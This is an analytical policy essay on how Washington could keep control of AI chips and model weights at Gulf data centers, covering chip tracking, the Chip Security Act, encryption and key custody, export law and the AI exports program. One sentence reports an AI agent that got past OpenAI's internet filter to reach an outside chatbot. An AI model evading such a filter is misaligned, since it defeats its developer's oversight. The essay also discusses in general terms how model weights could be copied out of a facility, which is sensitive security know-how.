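It is less clear how well Fleet Intelligence can establish a location. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* reports that Nvidia had developed software that estimates a chip's position from network delays. The technical introduction describes machines that the customer enrolls under a particular site, and doesn't mention measuring their response times. Tom's Hardware adds that Nvidia does not automatically receive location data from every customer. A host that seized a site could also remove the program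 from the servers, and the chips would keep working without it.

Installation was voluntary at first. In November 2026 Bloomberg reported that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require the software for all "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Core42 and Humain probably fall into this group, while American companies with clusters in the Gulf do not.

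Nvidia said more than 100,000 chips were already covered, which is less than a third of what a 1 GW cluster would need. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) reports that the company gave neither a starting date nor the method for verifying locations during audits. Nvidia disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

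BIS had not yet made delay-based checks part of its controls in September 2026, when Avellar and Grunewald described the method as new to export enforcement. BIS relies mostly on documents and visits. For example, its "validated end user" programme lets approved foreign data centers receive chips under a general authorisation, but they must keep inventories and report to BIS twice a year.

### The Chip Security Act

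Congress may soon pass the Chip Security Act, a bipartisan bill that would direct the Commerce Department to ensure that advanced AI chips sent abroad have some means of verifying that nobody has diverted them. Its sponsors introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025, during Trump's tour of the Gulf. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act*.

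In July 2026, *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported that senators planned to attach it to the annual defence bill. The last lawmaker whose consent they needed agreed on 3 December, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still has to pass the defence bill, which it has done every year for the past half century.

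The Chip Security Act would require less than its name may suggest. The version that the committee approved in March, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), lists several acceptable mechanisms. The Commerce Department could choose periodic on-site audits, which need no new technology in the chip. A July 2025 draft, U.S. House's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), would also have accepted certificates from a US-headquartered company that kept continuous, secure control of the chips. An American operator in the Gulf could then have certified its own chips.

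Rehman has no legal training and is campaigning for faster action, but the dates she quotes are clear. The department would have a year after enactment to impose the basic requirement, up from 180 days in the original bill. It would have up to two years from enactment to assess stronger mechanisms, and two more years to require them if it wished. If the bill became law this December on those terms, the basic requirement could come as late as December 2027 and any stronger one as late as December 2030.

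Later changes have loosened the bill further. The March version required the department to write a rule making companies report evidence of tampering. Under a June amendment (U.S. House, 2026), the rule "may include" such reporting. The amendment also calls for flexibility in countries whose laws restrict the movement of data. Gulf governments could use such laws to limit what the chips report. Eastland's sources called the changes made in the final negotiations minimal.

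The requirement in the March text applies to chips exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. It would apparently not cover chips already in Abu Dhabi when it takes effect unless they changed hands. In the meantime, G42 and the American companies on the UAE list can import chips without a licence, so the requirement may not cover much of the region's first large cluster.

The bill does not require a shutdown mechanism. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* carried a 2025 report that the original version left room for later measures, including remote kill switches. The provision on stronger mechanisms may still allow kill switches, depending on how the Commerce Department interprets it. The department would have to justify them as a way to prevent diversion, which is a different purpose from stopping a training run at an approved site.

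Industry has opposed the bill partly on technical grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements untested and potentially infeasible. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) relays an MIT Technology Review interview in which Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, recalled Nvidia's representatives reacting in private with "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster wants the bill to pass, and Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not comment on his account. But Nvidia's decision a few weeks later to require Fleet Intelligence makes his account more believable.

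### Attackers, foreign buyers and China

Nvidia has become more willing to track chips but still publicly opposes disabling them. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* that a kill switch would be "a gift to hackers and hostile actors", because one flaw could let an attacker disable machines everywhere. His example was the Clipper Chip, an encryption device promoted by the US government in 1993 that would have let it access users' encrypted communications. Researchers found serious flaws in the chip, and its built-in access undermined users' trust.

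The danger is real, but it differs between the two designs. If chips obey stop signals, someone who stole the signing key could shut down any of them. A thief who stole the key for signing permissions could keep forbidden chips running but could not use it to stop anyone else's. Stopping those would mean keeping the licensing authority offline until the permissions ran out, which would give engineers time to respond. Supporters of remote disablement therefore have a better answer to Reber if they propose expiring permissions, and they can reduce the risk further by requiring several organisations to sign.

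Reber also notes that CT scanners, air-traffic radar and self-driving cars use Nvidia processors. Few of these need the data center chips that export controls cover, so lawmakers could exempt them. His comparison with a car whose dealer keeps a remote control for the parking brake is harder to dismiss. The president would want roughly that kind of control in Abu Dhabi, and a customer like G42 would have good reason to object.

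The commercial objection is that foreign buyers will go elsewhere. The Semiconductor Industry Association has warned that rushing to mandate unproven features could undermine global trust in American chips, according to *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. But GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis argued in a June 2026 letter to congressional leaders that reliable verification would speed up export approvals, open new markets and lead to larger contracts. Sputnik's *美媒：美国多家网络安全公司支持一项旨在防止人工智能芯片走私到中国和其他国家的法案* (2026), which summarises an NBC report on the letter, notes that the three companies develop location technology and would profit from the bill.

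In the Gulf, the three companies are probably right about location checks. Humain and G42 waited months for their first approvals, and G42 has already offered American officials cryptographic tracking of its chips. Buyers that keep their chips where they should be lose little by proving it. A shutdown mechanism would be much less welcome, because it would give Washington power over buyers that had broken no rule and would be awkward for G42's "sovereign AI" business. Gulf buyers might accept it anyway while Huawei cannot replace American chips, but they would have a stronger reason to help Huawei catch up.

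China's treatment of Nvidia in 2025 shows that a foreign government may need little evidence to become suspicious of US chips. Nvidia designed the H20 chip for the Chinese market to comply with US export rules. In July, after Washington had again allowed H20 sales, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chip had a back door, or hidden means of access, PC Gamer reported. The regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips. Nvidia denied this, and the regulator published no proof. In August, Bloomberg reported that Chinese officials were urging companies to avoid the H20, especially for government work.

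Beijing also wanted Chinese companies to buy from Huawei and other domestic suppliers, so the episode is weak evidence of how the UAE or Saudi Arabia would react. But it supports Nvidia's argument that talk of such features can reduce sales, because the Chip Security Act had not yet reached a committee vote. Refusing to build in controls didn't protect Nvidia from the accusation, though, and a published mechanism that customers could inspect might cause less suspicion than a denial they cannot check. Nvidia has taken this approach with Fleet Intelligence, releasing the code of the program that runs on customers' servers.

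### Chips in someone else's building

Anyone who has a chip can spend as long as they like trying to disable its controls. A government with good laboratories, thousands of identical chips and no fear of prosecution is much more capable of this than a smuggler. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* doubts that today's chips would withstand a determined attempt. It says the H100 appears to have some protection against reinstalling older firmware, but that this is probably too weak, so secure controls might need new chips.

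In reply to the objection that location checks can be evaded, Avellar and Grunewald argue that a check can still be useful if it makes evasion more expensive. They were writing about smuggling, where extra cost can make a trade unprofitable. A host government in a crisis over a frontier model might pay almost any price, and would care more about time than money.

A lock that took the host three months to defeat would still serve the president's immediate purpose. The host would have to unlock nearly all of the tens of thousands of chips that a run in progress needs. This would be slow if each chip had its own key and had to be unlocked separately, and fast if the host found a flaw common to all of them. A host that expected trouble could also start its research years earlier, on chips it had bought legally.

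The same lock would do much less to stop the host from using a finished model, because the host could run it on a few thousand older or Chinese chips that have no lock. The lock would have to hold for years to prevent growth, but Washington could reinforce it by refusing to sell replacements to anyone whose chips showed signs of tampering.

When G42's licence-free approval comes up for renewal in April, Washington could ask for new chips to have a permission to run that expires. The Emirati government would have some reason to agree if it wanted the approval extended, but G42 could keep running the chips it had already imported, which would have no such lock.

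## Keeping model weights out of the host government's reach

A lock on the chips would not stop a host from running a finished model, because that takes only a few thousand chips of almost any kind. To prevent that, the American company has to keep the weights from leaking, even though they are on machines in a building that somebody else may own. This is hardest during training, because the weights are then in many places at once.

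### Where the weights are during a run

A training run starts from random numbers or, if the company is building on an existing model, from weights it sends to the site. Software on the cluster reads the weights from storage into the servers' memory and then into the chips' memory. A large model does not fit on one chip, so each chip holds a piece. At every step the chips process some data, exchange results over the internal network and adjust their pieces. At regular intervals the software gathers the pieces and writes a new checkpoint to storage. Engineers load some checkpoints onto other machines to test the model, and the company may send copies to the United States as a backup.

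Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Engineers can encrypt data at rest (on a drive), in transit (on a network) or in use (while a processor works on it).

| Where the weights are | Protection | When someone on site could read them |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints on storage drives | Encryption at rest | Only with the key |
| The line to the United States | Encryption in transit, which is routine | Only with the key |
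| The network between the chips | Encryption in transit, which operators may leave off because it can slow the exchange | Whenever it is off |
| Memory of the servers and chips | Encryption in use, if the hardware supports it and the operator turns it on | Otherwise, throughout the run |

Weights are hardest to protect in memory, because chips cannot compute on encrypted data at a useful speed. The best available protection is confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted everywhere except inside a protected part of the processor, so that even an administrator with full control of the server's software cannot read it. Before the company sends the decryption key, the processor must send back a signed record of its firmware and settings, which shows that the protection is on. Nvidia has offered confidential computing on its data center chips since the H100.

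Published research has found that protected hardware is much weaker against someone who physically holds the machine than against someone attacking it over a network. A cloud customer worried about hackers may accept that weakness, but it matters more in Abu Dhabi, where the company may need protection from its landlord or the host government.

### Who holds the keys

Storage systems commonly encrypt each file with its own key and then encrypt that key with a master key. If the master key never leaves a secure device in Virginia, a machine in Abu Dhabi can open a checkpoint only after that device has unlocked the checkpoint's key. The company's engineers can lock every checkpoint at once by refusing requests to unlock these keys. They do not have to find the files, so this also works on forgotten backups and on encrypted drives that someone has carried away.

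Withholding the key also works if the host government cuts the machines' outside connection. That would block a command to delete the files, but it would also prevent the machines from getting a key. A chip permission that expires has the same advantage.

Withholding the key would not immediately stop a run in progress, because the chips already have the decrypted weights in memory. But large runs often fail and restart from a checkpoint. Meta's Llama 3 run stopped about once every three hours, and each restart required reading the weights from storage again. If the machines in Abu Dhabi had to obtain a new key for every restart, the run would probably last only a few more hours. If the software kept an unlocked key on site for convenience, the run could continue. Under the stricter arrangement, however, a broken undersea cable could also stop the company's own training.

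The main limit on key custody is that it only affects encrypted copies. A copy of the weights made after decryption needs no key, and nothing the company does in Virginia can affect it.

The same technology can also protect a host's data from Washington. *The United Arab Emirates’ AI Ambitions*, from the Washington think tank CSIS (the Center for Strategic and International Studies), describes four researchers' visit to the UAE in late 2024, which the Emirati embassy helped organise. They learned that Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, encrypts customers' data with software built on Microsoft's confidential computing service. The US CLOUD Act lets American authorities demand data that companies under US jurisdiction hold abroad. According to G42, a foreign government using such a law could obtain data protected by Core42's software but not read it. One G42 representative said this would let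 the company technically comply with foreign laws while still protecting "sovereign" data.

This weakens the case for turning G42 into an American company, since a US court that ordered it to hand over files might receive only encrypted ones.

### How long it takes to copy a model

The time needed to copy a model over a network depends on the number of parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) *N*, the bytes used to store each one *b*, and the speed of the line *R* in bits per second. A byte is eight bits, so the time *t* in seconds is

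*t* = 8 × *N* × *b* / *R*

A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up 10^12 bytes, or 1 terabyte (TB). Copying it over a 10 Gbit/s line, an ordinary speed for a single server, takes 8 × 10^12 / 10^10 = 800 seconds, or a little over 13 minutes.

One byte per parameter is a compressed format for running a finished model, and companies often store two bytes instead. A full training checkpoint is larger because it also includes a record of recent adjustments, which the software needs to resume the run. With a common training method, a checkpoint can take 12 bytes per parameter.

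| What someone copies | Size | At 1 Gbit/s | At 10 Gbit/s | At 100 Gbit/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compressed weights | 1 TB | 2 h 13 min | 13 min | 80 seconds |
| Weights at two bytes each | 2 TB | 4 h 27 min | 27 min | Under 3 min |
| Full training checkpoint | 12 TB | 26 h 40 min | 2 h 40 min | 16 min |

These times assume nothing else is using the line. A company can make copying much slower by limiting how fast data leaves the site. At 10 Mbit/s, even the compressed weights would take more than nine days to copy. A site that serves a model to users can work under a fairly low limit because text answers are very small. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had begun to restrict outgoing data in this way.

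The limit on outbound data slows remote theft of the weights, which gives the company time to notice. It does little against people inside the building, who could copy the weights to a portable drive without using the outside network.

Copying weights also differs from seizing chips because nobody can reverse it. A 1 GW cluster has nearly 5,000 racks, each weighing more than a tonne. If a host seized them, the owner would know at once, the two governments could negotiate their return, and inspectors could count what came back. When someone copies the weights, the company still has the original, so it may never discover the theft. Even if it did, and the host agreed to return the weights, no inspection could prove that the host had deleted every copy.

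Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, accepts that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. A secret copy held by one government is less dangerous than published weights, since that government would have reasons not to share it. But Washington's remaining chokepoint would be the chips, which are a poor one when the host already has tens of thousands of them.

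The stolen model would also not improve unless the host could develop it further, and its lead over freely available models might last only a year or two. That should reassure the president somewhat if he is worried about losing a technological race, but not much if he is worried that the model can break into power grids.

### How well laboratories protect their weights

The usual scale for weight security comes from a 2024 RAND report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It has five levels, each defined by the strongest attacker that a system could probably withstand.

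| Level | Attackers it should withstand |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state cyber agencies |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable of those agencies |

*Securing AI Model Weights*, by the security company Irregular, summarizes a report that the company's chief executive co-wrote. The report identifies 38 distinct kinds of attack and estimates which attackers could carry out each one.

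In 2024 the laboratories were well short of the upper security levels. According to CSIS, RAND's analysis showed that weights needed significantly better protection than any AI company or cloud provider then achieved. Some developers still kept weights on researchers' own equipment and laptops, according to *Security*, a later talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, though the speaker expected this to become less common.

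Newer evidence shows progress, but most of it comes from the companies themselves. The security standard that Anthropic adopted in May 2025 is meant to protect against criminals, corporate spies and ordinary insiders. The company did not claim that it would stop a sophisticated insider or a state that specifically targeted Anthropic. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) proposes requirements for the top security level, where the attacker may have expertise years ahead of anything public. It is a first revision, so the requirements are still unsettled. The agent that got past OpenAI's internet filter in September 2026 only queried a chatbot, which involves far less data than sending out a terabyte, but OpenAI had not intended to allow any such connection.

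The leading laboratories are therefore probably near the middle of RAND's scale, which ranks attackers by skill and resources. A cluster in Abu Dhabi is less secure than the company's general level suggests, because much of the protection at the higher levels comes from guards, locked rooms and trusted staff. A host government less skilled than the best state hackers may still be able to take the weights, because it can replace the guards.

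### What is known about safeguards at Emirati sites

The most detailed public account of an Emirati site comes from CSIS. The four researchers toured a 21 MW data center that G42 and its subsidiary Khazna had built for Microsoft. G42 also gave them documents that list several kinds of safeguard:

- ordinary rules on staff, computer security and access to the campus;
- conditions in US export licences, such as inspections, record keeping and reporting violations to BIS;
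- more than 100 controls that G42 adopted voluntarily from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology;
- stricter checks on customers, especially those training frontier models.

CSIS also cites a Semafor report that the G42 sites operated by Microsoft use "military-grade encryption", a phrase with no exact technical meaning. According to the same report, Pentagon contractors audit the sites for weaknesses that China could exploit. G42 said it had removed Chinese hardware worth $1.7 billion to $2 billion from its data centers, and Microsoft officials told the researchers that their staff had watched some of the removal.

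The researchers saw the building but could check little else. They wrote that they were "not in a position to fully verify" G42's claims, but found them plausible and consistent with normal industry practice. They questioned whether normal practice was enough, because commercial security is mainly meant to stop criminals and protect privacy. The UAE paid for some of their travel, although CSIS reports that the Emirati government neither funded the paper nor had any input into its content.

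The safeguards on the list are meant to keep out China, criminals and unauthorised customers. None is aimed at the Emirati government, and G42 was unlikely to offer one that was, given who chairs the company. CSIS also mentions reports that G42 absorbed large parts of DarkMatter, the company that ran hacking operations for the government. If those reports are right, G42 employs some of the people best able to get at its American tenants' weights.

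The account is also two years old, and the site was for running models, not training them. Stargate UAE is many times larger. The partners' 2025 announcement named the companies that would build and operate it, but not who would hold the encryption keys. One part of G42's list has also weakened, because its licence-free imports since July 2026 carry no licence conditions.

### The control on weights that never took effect

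The US government briefly had a rule that would have covered some of these weights directly. The Biden administration published the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in its last week in office. The rule is better known for its limits on chip exports, but it also created a new export category, 4E091, for the weights of certain advanced models. According to GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, companies would have needed a licence to export these weights, send them from one foreign country to another, or transfer them within a foreign country.

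The control would have excluded open weights, which anyone can download, and closed models trained with fewer than 10^26 computing operations, according to the law firm King & Spalding. But it would have covered weights produced abroad on advanced chips made with US technology. That provision is the important one for the president's problem, because a model trained in Abu Dhabi may never cross an American border, and without such a rule it is hard to say that anyone has exported it.

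Companies were supposed to start complying on 15 May 2025. Two days earlier, BIS announced that it would not enforce the framework. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* reports that the head of BIS told enforcement officials not to enforce it. The text stayed on the books for another 18 months, until the November 2026 rule on renting out compute removed it. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) quotes the statement in that rule that the framework "has never been enforced", and Morrison Foerster confirms that the rule also removed the category for weights. BIS kept the worldwide reach of its controls on the chips themselves.

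Washington lost less by not having a licence requirement than this history might suggest. The requirement would have usefully let BIS set security conditions before an American company put weights in the Gulf, but BIS could not have used it to recover a copy that a government had already taken.

### What Washington can still order

No published export category now specifically covers model weights. If an American company keeps its weights secret, they probably still fall under the EAR, in a residual class of goods and technology that can go to most countries without a licence. Export law therefore allows an American company to send its best model to its own machines in Abu Dhabi, unless BIS tells it that it needs a licence.

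BIS did so in June 2026, in the letter that led Anthropic to withdraw its two newest models. According to The Straits Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened the company with criminal and civil penalties if it did not comply. Mayer Brown sets out the two legal grounds. One is a power in the 2018 export control act to impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule on goods that might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. An expert quoted in The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) believed the department had never used the interim-control power before.

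Lawyers doubted that the letter was valid, mainly because of how Anthropic delivers its models. Reddie (2026) points out in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that the weights stay in the United States while people around the world use the model through the internet. BIS had advised companies three times between 2009 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if no software or technology is transferred. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued, arguing that the department had exceeded its authority. But Lutnick exempted some trusted partners on 26 June, and the department dropped the requirement entirely four days later.

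Much of this doubt disappears when a company sends the weights themselves abroad, because a file sent from Virginia to Abu Dhabi is a much more conventional export than a chatbot's answer. The same kind of letter could therefore stop an American company from sending further weights to the Gulf, and BIS would have a stronger legal basis than it did in June. Mayer Brown adds that BIS could publish a general control through a temporary category for newly identified technologies, which would give all developers the same rule.

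Weights trained entirely in the Gulf are harder for the US to control legally now that the provision on foreign-made weights is gone. BIS could argue that they contain or derive from American training code, and it could order the American company not to transfer them to anyone in the UAE. The company would presumably not want to give its weights to the Emirati government anyway. The order would help if the company were careless or compliant, but it would not stop the government from taking the weights without the company's consent.

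Washington's remaining control over weights therefore depends on the company that receives the order and on where that company keeps the files and keys. That control is strongest before the weights leave the United States, weaker while they are encrypted abroad, and almost gone once someone else has a readable copy.

### Training abroad compared with serving abroad

Training models on a foreign cluster carries different risks from serving finished ones there. A company that only serves models abroad can choose which one to expose, and could keep its newest model at home and send the previous generation. A G42 executive told the CSIS researchers that he supported a similar approach to chips, in which the United States would keep the best ones to itself for perhaps six months. A company serving models abroad could also run them in confidential computing mode, limit outgoing data and send no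 training code.

Training abroad exposes much more than running a finished model there. The newest weights exist at the site before they exist anywhere else, and the company has to update them constantly across thousands of chips. The checkpoints contain what the host would need to continue the run. The training code and data have to be there too, and local staff may learn how the team works. RAND observes in a follow-up to its 2024 report that a company can centralise and secure weights, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents, messages and people and is much harder to contain. A host that copied a training run would get a good start on the next model as well as the current one.

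Serving a model in the host country exposes its weights for as long as customers use it. Copies may sit at several sites for a year or more, which gives the host more opportunities to take one. A training run exposes the weights for less time, but they are a more valuable target, especially in the last weeks. Moving the final stage of training to the United States would reduce the risk, but the host might still keep an earlier checkpoint.

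A company can keep its model weights out of the host government's reach by serving Gulf customers from the United States. Abu Dhabi is about 11,300 km from the data centers in northern Virginia, so a signal in a glass fibre needs at least 0.11 seconds for the round trip. Most chatbot users would hardly notice the delay, but it matters more for voice calls and for software agents that exchange many short messages. Law and electricity are stronger reasons to build in the Gulf. CSIS notes that Emirati health data generally has to stay in the country, and American companies are short of power at home. These reasons justify some serving in the UAE, particularly for Emirati customers, but only the power shortage is also a reason to train frontier models there.

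### Data embassies

Some governments have tried to protect foreign data by treaty. In 2017 Estonia, which feared losing its state records in an attack or occupation, agreed with Luxembourg to keep backup copies in a data center there. Luxembourg promised that its authorities would not enter or search the premises without Estonia's consent. The arrangement became known as a data embassy, although it is not a diplomatic mission.

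Gulf countries have adapted the idea to attract business. A 2018 law in Bahrain lets foreign customers' data remain under their own country's law. Saudi Arabia published a draft law in April 2025 that would let foreign governments and companies operate data centers under foreign law by agreement. According to CSIS, G42 and Microsoft have proposed a similar "trusted data zone" in Kenya, where data from other countries could stay under those countries' laws.

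An agreement of this kind would help an American AI company in an ordinary legal dispute. It could stop a local court or regulator from demanding weights under Emirati law, and the company's lawyers could cite it if an official made the demand informally. It might also make a US order to stop a run valid at the site, so that a local manager who obeyed it would not be breaking his contract or the law. But the Estonian treaty protects a state's own records, so a commercial company's weights would need explicit protection. The host could also withdraw from the agreement.

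In a crisis, the building's legal status would offer much less protection. Legal status has failed to protect even real embassies. When Iranian militants occupied the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran's government backed them, despite its treaty obligations and an order from the International Court of Justice to release the hostages. Embassy staff had shredded some of their secret papers before the militants reached them, but the Iranians pieced many of the strips back together and published the contents.

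A data embassy would protect weights better if the agreement also let the United States post its own guards and technicians in the server rooms. The host could not then copy the weights secretly and would have to force its way in. The guards could not hold off an army, but they could raise the alarm and switch off the machines, which clears the decrypted weights from memory. If the decryption keys were kept in the United States, the host would be left with only encrypted drives.

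## The American AI exports program and its assumption that control follows the chips

The Trump administration's main policy for selling AI abroad depends more on how hard it would be for customers to switch suppliers than on access controls and physical security. Officials expect that countries whose data centers, companies and public services run on American technology will come to rely on it, and that this will give Washington influence over their governments. If they are right, the UAE may never refuse a request from the president, because it would have too much to lose.

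### What the program sells

Trump set out the policy on 23 July 2025 in an executive order, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025). He told the Commerce Department to recruit groups of companies that would sell "full-stack" packages of chips, cloud services, data systems, models, security, and applications for fields such as health care or farming. Each group had to name its target countries and explain "at a high level" who would build, own and operate the data centers.

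In return, the government would offer loans, guarantees, equity investment and political risk insurance, which typically pays investors when a foreign government seizes their property. The order comes no closer than this to addressing the possibility of a hostile host government. A payout would compensate the company but would not shut down the seized machines.

The International Trade Administration set out the detailed conditions in April 2026 in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026). An American company must lead each consortium. At least 51% of the hardware's value should normally be American, and Americans should normally own at least 51% of the company behind the model.

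Some of the exceptions matter for control. A package may include an open-weight model from a foreign owner if an American company provides the integration and support, but anyone with the weights can run the model without that company. In exceptional cases a foreign firm can also be the main supplier of hardware or models in its own country, so in principle an Emirati company could fill that role in the UAE. Applicants do not usually have to name the local firms that will install and maintain the equipment, but none can be from a "country of concern". Commerce could therefore approve a package without knowing who would have physical access to the machines.

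Companies submitted 78 applications by the end of June. On 16 November 2026 the department announced the first 33 consortia under the program's new name, the American SI Exports Program. SI stands for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term. Nineteen companies lead the groups, including Microsoft, IBM and Snowflake, according to Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs*. Press reports had called the expected winners "national champions", which is confusing because the call for proposals uses almost the same phrase for the foreign firms admitted as exceptions.

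American diplomats will now show the packages to foreign buyers as a "menu". The chosen groups can receive introductions to foreign governments, priority in licence reviews and referrals for federal financing, but are not guaranteed a licence, a loan or a customer. From 30 November companies can also apply for help with a single foreign deal, supplying only the layers it requires. A buyer could then take American chips and get its models elsewhere, which the full-stack approach was meant to discourage.

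*It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) argues that the administration should use the program as economic statecraft instead of approving deals that industry would pursue anyway. The program's first list of consortia gives this argument some support, since it includes Salesforce, a business software company that says it already supports government work in more than 30 countries (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia*).

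### Pax Silica

The exports program's diplomatic counterpart is Pax Silica, a partnership that the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure AI supply chains. It had 24 members by June 2026, according to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026). The UAE and Qatar take part. In August the State Department added a program to speed up trade in AI-related materials with allies, according to PYMNTS's *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (2026).

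On 15 November, the day before the Commerce Department published its list, ten participants signed the San Francisco Declaration. The UAE and Qatar signed, but Saudi Arabia did not. The signatories agreed that countries become more resilient by "reducing excessive dependencies" and building trusted capabilities among themselves (text reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations*, 2026). They also proposed five working groups, on subjects such as supply chains and the security of AI systems.

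Washington was presumably thinking of dependence on China, but the wording covers dependence on any supplier. Israel's announcement described the aim as "Collaborative Sovereignty", with less reliance on outside suppliers, according to Israel National News' *Israel signs landmark US-led agreement to protect critical AI technologies*. The signatories also reaffirmed that they would protect critical infrastructure from "undue access, influence, or control". If American engineers shut down a cluster that the UAE regarded as critical infrastructure, Emirati officials could quote that phrase back to Washington.

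### How adoption is supposed to become influence

Officials openly state the first part of their argument, that the US must export AI to keep its lead. William Kimmitt, the under secretary of commerce for international trade, said that American leadership in AI "depends on our ability to export our AI to allies", in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Announces New American AI Exports Program Phase* (2026). The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called a failure to meet foreign demand "an unforced error" that would send customers to America's rivals. David Sacks similarly measures success by how much of the world runs on the "American tech stack".

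In July 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained on CNBC why the government would again let Nvidia sell a weaker chip to China. He said the idea was to sell enough that Chinese developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". Trump's order is less blunt and mentions dependence only when it calls for reducing dependence on adversaries' technology.

The reasoning is much older than AI. In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that a country gains influence over a trading partner when it can interrupt trade that the partner would find hard to do without. Even a large exporter can only threaten to withhold future sales if it cannot stop customers from using what they have already bought.

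Adopting American technology creates some dependence. Engineers learn Nvidia's programming tools, agencies move their records to American clouds, and leaving becomes more expensive every year. But a customer can depend on American chips without depending on American models. In September 2025 an Abu Dhabi university and G42 released K2 Think, a reasoning model that they built on an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba and ran on chips from the American company Cerebras. The project brought business to an American chipmaker but gave no American model developer any leverage over the product.

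Supporters who say that exports bring control may mean a large market share, buyers' continuing need for American services, or the ability to stop buyers from using the exported technology. The program's documents provide for these to very different degrees.

| Possible meaning | What the program's documents provide | Effect on a run in Abu Dhabi |
|---|---|---|
| Market share: foreign buyers choose American products | This is the main purpose. Ownership and content rules, diplomacy and finance all serve it | None |
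| Service ties: buyers go on needing American accounts, updates and support | Applicants must explain who will operate and support the package. Only for open-weight models must an American company provide support | Work becomes harder over time, and may stop quickly if an American company runs the machines |
| Ability to stop use: someone in the United States holds keys, accounts or locks that the host cannot replace | No requirement, though officials could raise the matter when they judge whether a package serves the national interest | The run stops |

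The selection criteria show that the department had competition for buyers in mind. Applicants have to describe the foreign competition in their target markets, and their case is stronger if American help could sway a buyer choosing between American technology and that of a country of concern. They do not have to explain how they would suspend service or what the customer could still do afterwards.

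Two packages in the program could give Washington very different amounts of control. Salesforce's package runs on its own cloud, so the company could close a foreign ministry's account from California. A consortium that sold servers and an open-weight model to a state-owned data center would have no comparable way to cut off access. BIS could add shutdown terms to an export licence, but G42 and the main American companies in the UAE no longer need licences for most chips.

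### Nayara Energy and the International Criminal Court

Two disputes involving Microsoft show how quickly an American service can disappear. Neither customer was running an AI cluster.

The Russian oil company Rosneft owns 49% of Nayara Energy, which operates a large oil refinery at Vadinar in western India. The European Union imposed sanctions on Nayara on 18 July 2025. Four days later, Microsoft cut off Nayara's staff from Outlook e-mail and Teams. India had not adopted the EU's sanctions, and Nayara complained that Microsoft had locked it out of its own data and out of products it had paid for in full.

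Nayara switched its e-mail to the Indian provider Rediff and went to the Delhi High Court. Microsoft had restored the service by 30 July, so the court did not need to rule on whether Microsoft had the right to withdraw it. Microsoft said it was discussing continuity of service with the European Commission.

The episode lasted eight days. The refinery kept running throughout, though at a reduced rate because shipping companies and buyers were avoiding it. A cluster in Abu Dhabi is in a similar position. Its accounts could be cut off as quickly as Nayara's e-mail was, but the machines would still be in the building, and a host with its own administrators might be able to keep them working.

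The case at the International Criminal Court in The Hague is harder to interpret. In February 2025 Trump imposed sanctions on the court's chief prosecutor, Karim Khan, who had obtained an arrest warrant for Israel's prime minister. Americans who provided services to Khan risked prosecution. In May the Associated Press reported that Microsoft had cancelled his email address and that he had moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

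Microsoft denied that it had ever stopped or suspended its services to the court, but said it had been in contact with the court throughout the process that led to the "disconnection" of the sanctioned official. Both versions may be partly right, since the court could have kept its contract while one man lost his account. Microsoft has not explained publicly who closed the account, and the court may have done so to protect everyone else's. If so, the threat of sanctions was enough to get the account closed without a direct order.

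Customers responded with changes that will outlast the interruptions. In October 2025 the German newspaper Handelsblatt reported that the court would replace Microsoft's office software with openDesk, an open-source package from a company owned by the German government. In India that autumn, ministers publicly moved to Zoho, an Indian software company, and The Hindu reported that about 1.2 million central government employees now had e-mail on a Zoho system. Nayara's experience was at most one reason for the move, since the government had signed the Zoho contract in 2023 and American tariffs had made buying Indian products politically attractive.

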